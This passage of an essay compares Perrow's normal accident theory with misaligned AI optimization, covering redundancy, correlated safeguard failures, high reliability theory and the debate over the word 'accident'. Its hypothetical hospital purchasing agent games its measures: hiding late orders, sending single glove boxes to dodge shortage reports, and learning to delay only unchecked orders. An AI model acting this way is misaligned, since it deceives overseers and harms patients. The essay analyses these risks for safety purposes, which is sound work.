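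Separating parts from one another doesn't have this drawback, but people can disagree or be mistaken about whether the parts are separate. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how American and European regulators had identically worded rules about keeping an aircraft's backup wiring separate. The Europeans read theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the 747-400's wiring late in its certification. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents from one another, but they shared a package service.

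Making a system more linear removes unplanned connections but often has drawbacks. Perrow reported that Canadian reactors were more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The hospital could let the agent choose suppliers while a clerk sets the order dates from shelf counts. This would remove the hidden link between the accounts and the wards, so the orders would arrive on time. But the agent would still pursue low reported cost and might buy thinner gloves. Removing that goal would require a more drastic simplification, such as replacing the agent with a price list and written rules.

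Abandoning an AI system works against both system accidents and misaligned optimization, but for different reasons. Perrow thought that trying harder could not rid a complex, tightly coupled system of accidents, which is a reason to give up the technology. Misaligned optimization is hard to prevent because makers can't reliably check what a component has learned. Better methods might change that, which is a reason to wait. The contrast isn't perfect, because Perrow also wrote that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had found ways to become less so.

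In the comments on a 2023 post, AI researcher David Krueger said he thinks people could agree more easily never to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, than to wait until they could build it safely. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied that people might delay it for a while but could not put it off forever, so they would eventually need to know how to build it safely.

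### Who should be able to stop it?

Perrow's two properties require conflicting kinds of management. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, so they need to make the decisions. In a complex system, only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of small failures that interact unexpectedly, so they need the freedom to act. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both. He found that risky systems usually erred toward central control, and he saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

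A learned component seems to offer a way out because it can respond quickly while tracking local details. The hospital could let the agent manage every ward's supplies minute by minute. This might be an improvement if interacting failures were the only danger. But if the agent has the wrong goal, the hospital has given the most freedom to the part that causes the harm.

The two diagnoses also differ on who is likely to notice trouble. An operator may hear a pump stop, but the agent's late orders look like an ordinary bad week on any single ward. The pattern appears only when someone compares wards over several periods. Central managers could do that, but the accounts they see look excellent. So the hospital needs to send ward reports to someone who has the authority to stop the agent and no stake in the reported savings.

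### Adding safeguards

The most common response to a disaster is to add another safeguard. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied accidents with nuclear weapons, warned against doing this automatically. After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan acknowledged that leaders have to be seen to act after a disaster, but argued that more guards could increase the risk.

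*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarizes Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. First, one event can defeat several safeguards together. A single accident on a DC-10 airliner cut all three backup hydraulic lines because they ran through the same part of the aircraft. Second, people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. Third, people who feel safer take more risks. Norman adds that dedicated workers will defeat a safeguard that gets in the way of their work, for instance by propping open a locked door.

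A safeguard can also start an accident. Dulac and colleagues describe how a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

Downer gives an example in which redundancy increases the risk of disaster. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on one engine, that each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and that one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Four engines are less likely than two to all fail, but an explosion is more likely. The overall risk of disaster is about 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four.

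These effects may be weaker than Sagan feared. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown planners should think carefully, but not that more guards would do harm. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the two assumptions give very different results.

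| Guards | Effectiveness of the whole force, subtracting 15 points | Effectiveness of the whole force, multiplying by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Nobody had published data showing which curve was more accurate, so Bunn recommended using mock attacks to find out. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

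None of Sagan's three mechanisms requires a component with a wrong goal. When a component does have one, a safeguard no longer has a fixed chance of failing. Bunn notes that security systems, unlike systems built to withstand natural hazards and human error, face intelligent people who may think of an attack the designers didn't. He also objects to rating guards without naming the threat, because a force that easily stops three attackers may be hopeless against ten. Similarly, a safeguard that worked on a weaker or less persistent model may fail on a stronger or more persistent one. A process that keeps its progress can get past safeguards one at a time, so finding it and sending it back to the start may help more than adding another barrier.

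A new safeguard can also give the agent something new to exploit. Suppose the hospital starts penalizing the agent whenever a ward reports running out of gloves. The agent may learn to send each ward one box, which prevents the report but leaves the ward with too few gloves to treat its patients.

Safeguards that share a weakness are a problem under either diagnosis. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, that happens one time in ten, and the last nine techniques add nothing. Even if only one situation in a hundred defeats every technique, the chance of total failure can't fall below 1 percent, which is a hundred million times the figure for independent failures.

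Dung and Mai then compared seven real techniques for giving AI systems the intended goals against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three that are cheapest to use today are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. They share almost all of their weaknesses, partly because developers add all three to models trained in much the same way. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalizes badly to new situations, as the maze program did. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of experiments. If they are right, combining these techniques protects least against bad generalization, the danger that matters most here. They suggest favouring techniques that fail in different ways, even if each is less reliable. But the two techniques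 with the fewest weaknesses have a high "safety tax", meaning that they are expensive for developers or reduce performance, much as the safer Canadian reactors were less efficient.

Identical backups can fail together. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, both because of a number too large for them to handle. Downer reports that backups with different designs are more reliable than identical ones, but less reliable than independent ones would be, because engineers with similar training tend to produce similar designs. Using different sources of information can help more, as when navy navigators check a ship's satellite position against landmarks. The hospital could similarly check its accounts against a weekly count of the shelves.

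AI developers have a particular reason to worry about this because they increasingly use models to check other models. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), when similar models write, defend and test a program, the model that writes it can introduce a flaw that the other two can't see. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models like itself. METR faced a version of this problem when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of agents, including Sol itself.

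The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defence, including controls outside the model, but warns that these methods are unlikely to be enough because they focus on preventing accidents.

### After something goes wrong

Both diagnoses suggest that repairing one link after an incident won't be enough. After a system accident, the repair does little because the same combination will probably never recur. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow cites Scott Snook's study of two American fighters that shot down two helicopters full of UN peacekeeping officials. Only one of more than 1,000 sorties had gone wrong, and Perrow considered the hundreds of remedial steps that followed largely irrelevant. If the agent has a wrong goal, the harm is likely to recur by another route, as it did after OpenAI rebuilt its package service. The hospital should change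 how its parts connect if it had a system accident, and retrain or replace the agent if the goal was wrong.

Near misses are more informative when a component has a wrong goal, because the same goal produces all of them. A late order, a thin glove and a cost moved to another budget are all signs that the goal is low reported cost. Near misses in a complex plant may have little in common, although the operators at Three Mile Island could have learned almost exactly what they needed to know from the one at Davis-Besse.

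But studying near misses can backfire when the makers use them to train a learned component. If they penalize every late order they detect, training may produce an agent that delays only the orders nobody checks. Repairing a valve doesn't make its remaining faults harder to find. So some near misses may be more useful as evidence if the makers keep them out of training.

The two diagnoses also make accidents inevitable in different senses. Perrow claims that accidents are inevitable in a certain kind of system, however well people run it. Training does not inevitably produce a wrong goal, and makers who choose the right score and examples may avoid one. But once a component has a wrong goal and the means to pursue it, harm is far more certain than at any one plant of the kind Perrow describes.

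### The case for reliable organizations

The optimistic reply to Perrow is high reliability theory, which grew out of studies of organizations that run nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids with few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies it to AI. High-reliability organizations study every known failure and near miss, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They keep several interpretations of an event open, practise improvising, and allow any member of a team to halt operations. The US Navy adopted these practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner.

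Dietterich concludes that people should not deploy AI where the organization around it can't be this reliable. He contrasts two uses of face recognition by police. In 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales police found 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, about 91 percent of all alarms. Staff at an event could check every alarm by hand, but an officer wearing a body camera could not do so while facing someone believed to be armed. For some uses, then, the optimistic theory leads to Perrow's most drastic remedy, which is to abandon the technology.

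Dulac and colleagues doubt that high reliability theory applies to the hardest cases. They argue that the organizations studied were not really complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors with few connections between them. The people in these organizations also knew almost everything technical about their work, and nobody knows a large neural network that well. Perrow, who was defending his own rival theory, reports that Sagan compared the two theories with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found that high reliability theory fell short.

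Much of Dietterich's advice would also help if an AI had the wrong goal, especially being ready to stop runs like the one that OpenAI's on-call staff allowed to continue in June 2026. But Dietterich also proposes that AI systems monitor the people around them for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. This makes sense if the AI is reliable but sometimes makes mistakes. If it has the wrong goal, it could treat the manager who insists on counting shelves as the problem.

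### The dispute over the word "accident"

Krueger objects to the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post about existential risk, or "x-risk", the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He argues that the word suggests an effect nobody could have predicted, when the risk is painfully obvious and people are not taking it seriously enough. He also rejects "misuse", because it suggests a villain and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He therefore considers most of the risk "structural", like climate change, and expects companies to be reckless unless regulation stops them.

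Byrnes replied that people often get blamed for accidents. Someone who drives with his eyes closed on a dare and crashes through the front door of a shop has done so accidentally, but nobody thinks he is blameless. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wants a word for cases in which an AI does what its designers never wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI killing people means somebody told it to. Rob Bensinger, who also commented, worried that a term like "recklessness" would lead researchers to look for reckless feelings in themselves, find none and stop worrying. He would rather direct their attention to the properties of the AI. His own objection to "accident" is that it sounds minor.

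Krueger later clarified that he objects mainly to dividing all risks into accident and misuse, and Byrnes agreed that this is a bad division. The remaining dispute is partly about how people hear the word "accident", but Krueger also argued, more substantially, that a known side effect is not an accident. By that standard, the hospital's shortages would no longer count as accidents once the finance director understands them.

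Krueger's objection is stronger against "system accident" than against plain "accident". Perrow's purest case involves no serious wrongdoing, so a company that calls its disaster a system accident comes close to claiming innocence. But Perrow himself blamed the elites who chose to build dangerous systems, not the operators. He also thought that pressure to produce makes small failures more common, and he wanted companies to bear the costs of their accidents instead of passing them on to the public. He would probably have called an AI disaster brought on by a commercial race avoidable, as he did Bhopal, which is close to what Krueger wants the vocabulary to convey.

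*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) borrows its explanation, which relies on neither recklessness nor bad luck, from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. Before the disaster, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals on the shuttle's boosters, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Eventually, those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. The people who approved the last flight sincerely believed it was safe.

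Barkett and colleagues see the same four conditions at AI companies: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, organizational divisions that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and weak independent oversight. They think more rules alone won't help, because companies can drift while following all their own rules. They recommend safety teams that don't report to the managers responsible for releases, outside evaluators with their own funding, written replies to safety objections, and releases that advance only with positive evidence of safety.

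An agent with a wrong goal would make this drift more likely, because its results look good as long as people check only the measure it optimizes. Each time the purchasing agent cuts reported costs, it becomes harder for a ward nurse to argue that something is wrong. Requiring positive evidence of safety would help only if the evidence came from outside that measure.

Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive evidence of drift, since companies that revise their safety policies might instead be learning. They suggest checking whether the revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' moves, but leave that work for the future. They also acknowledge that AI companies think and write about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, although they doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures remain.
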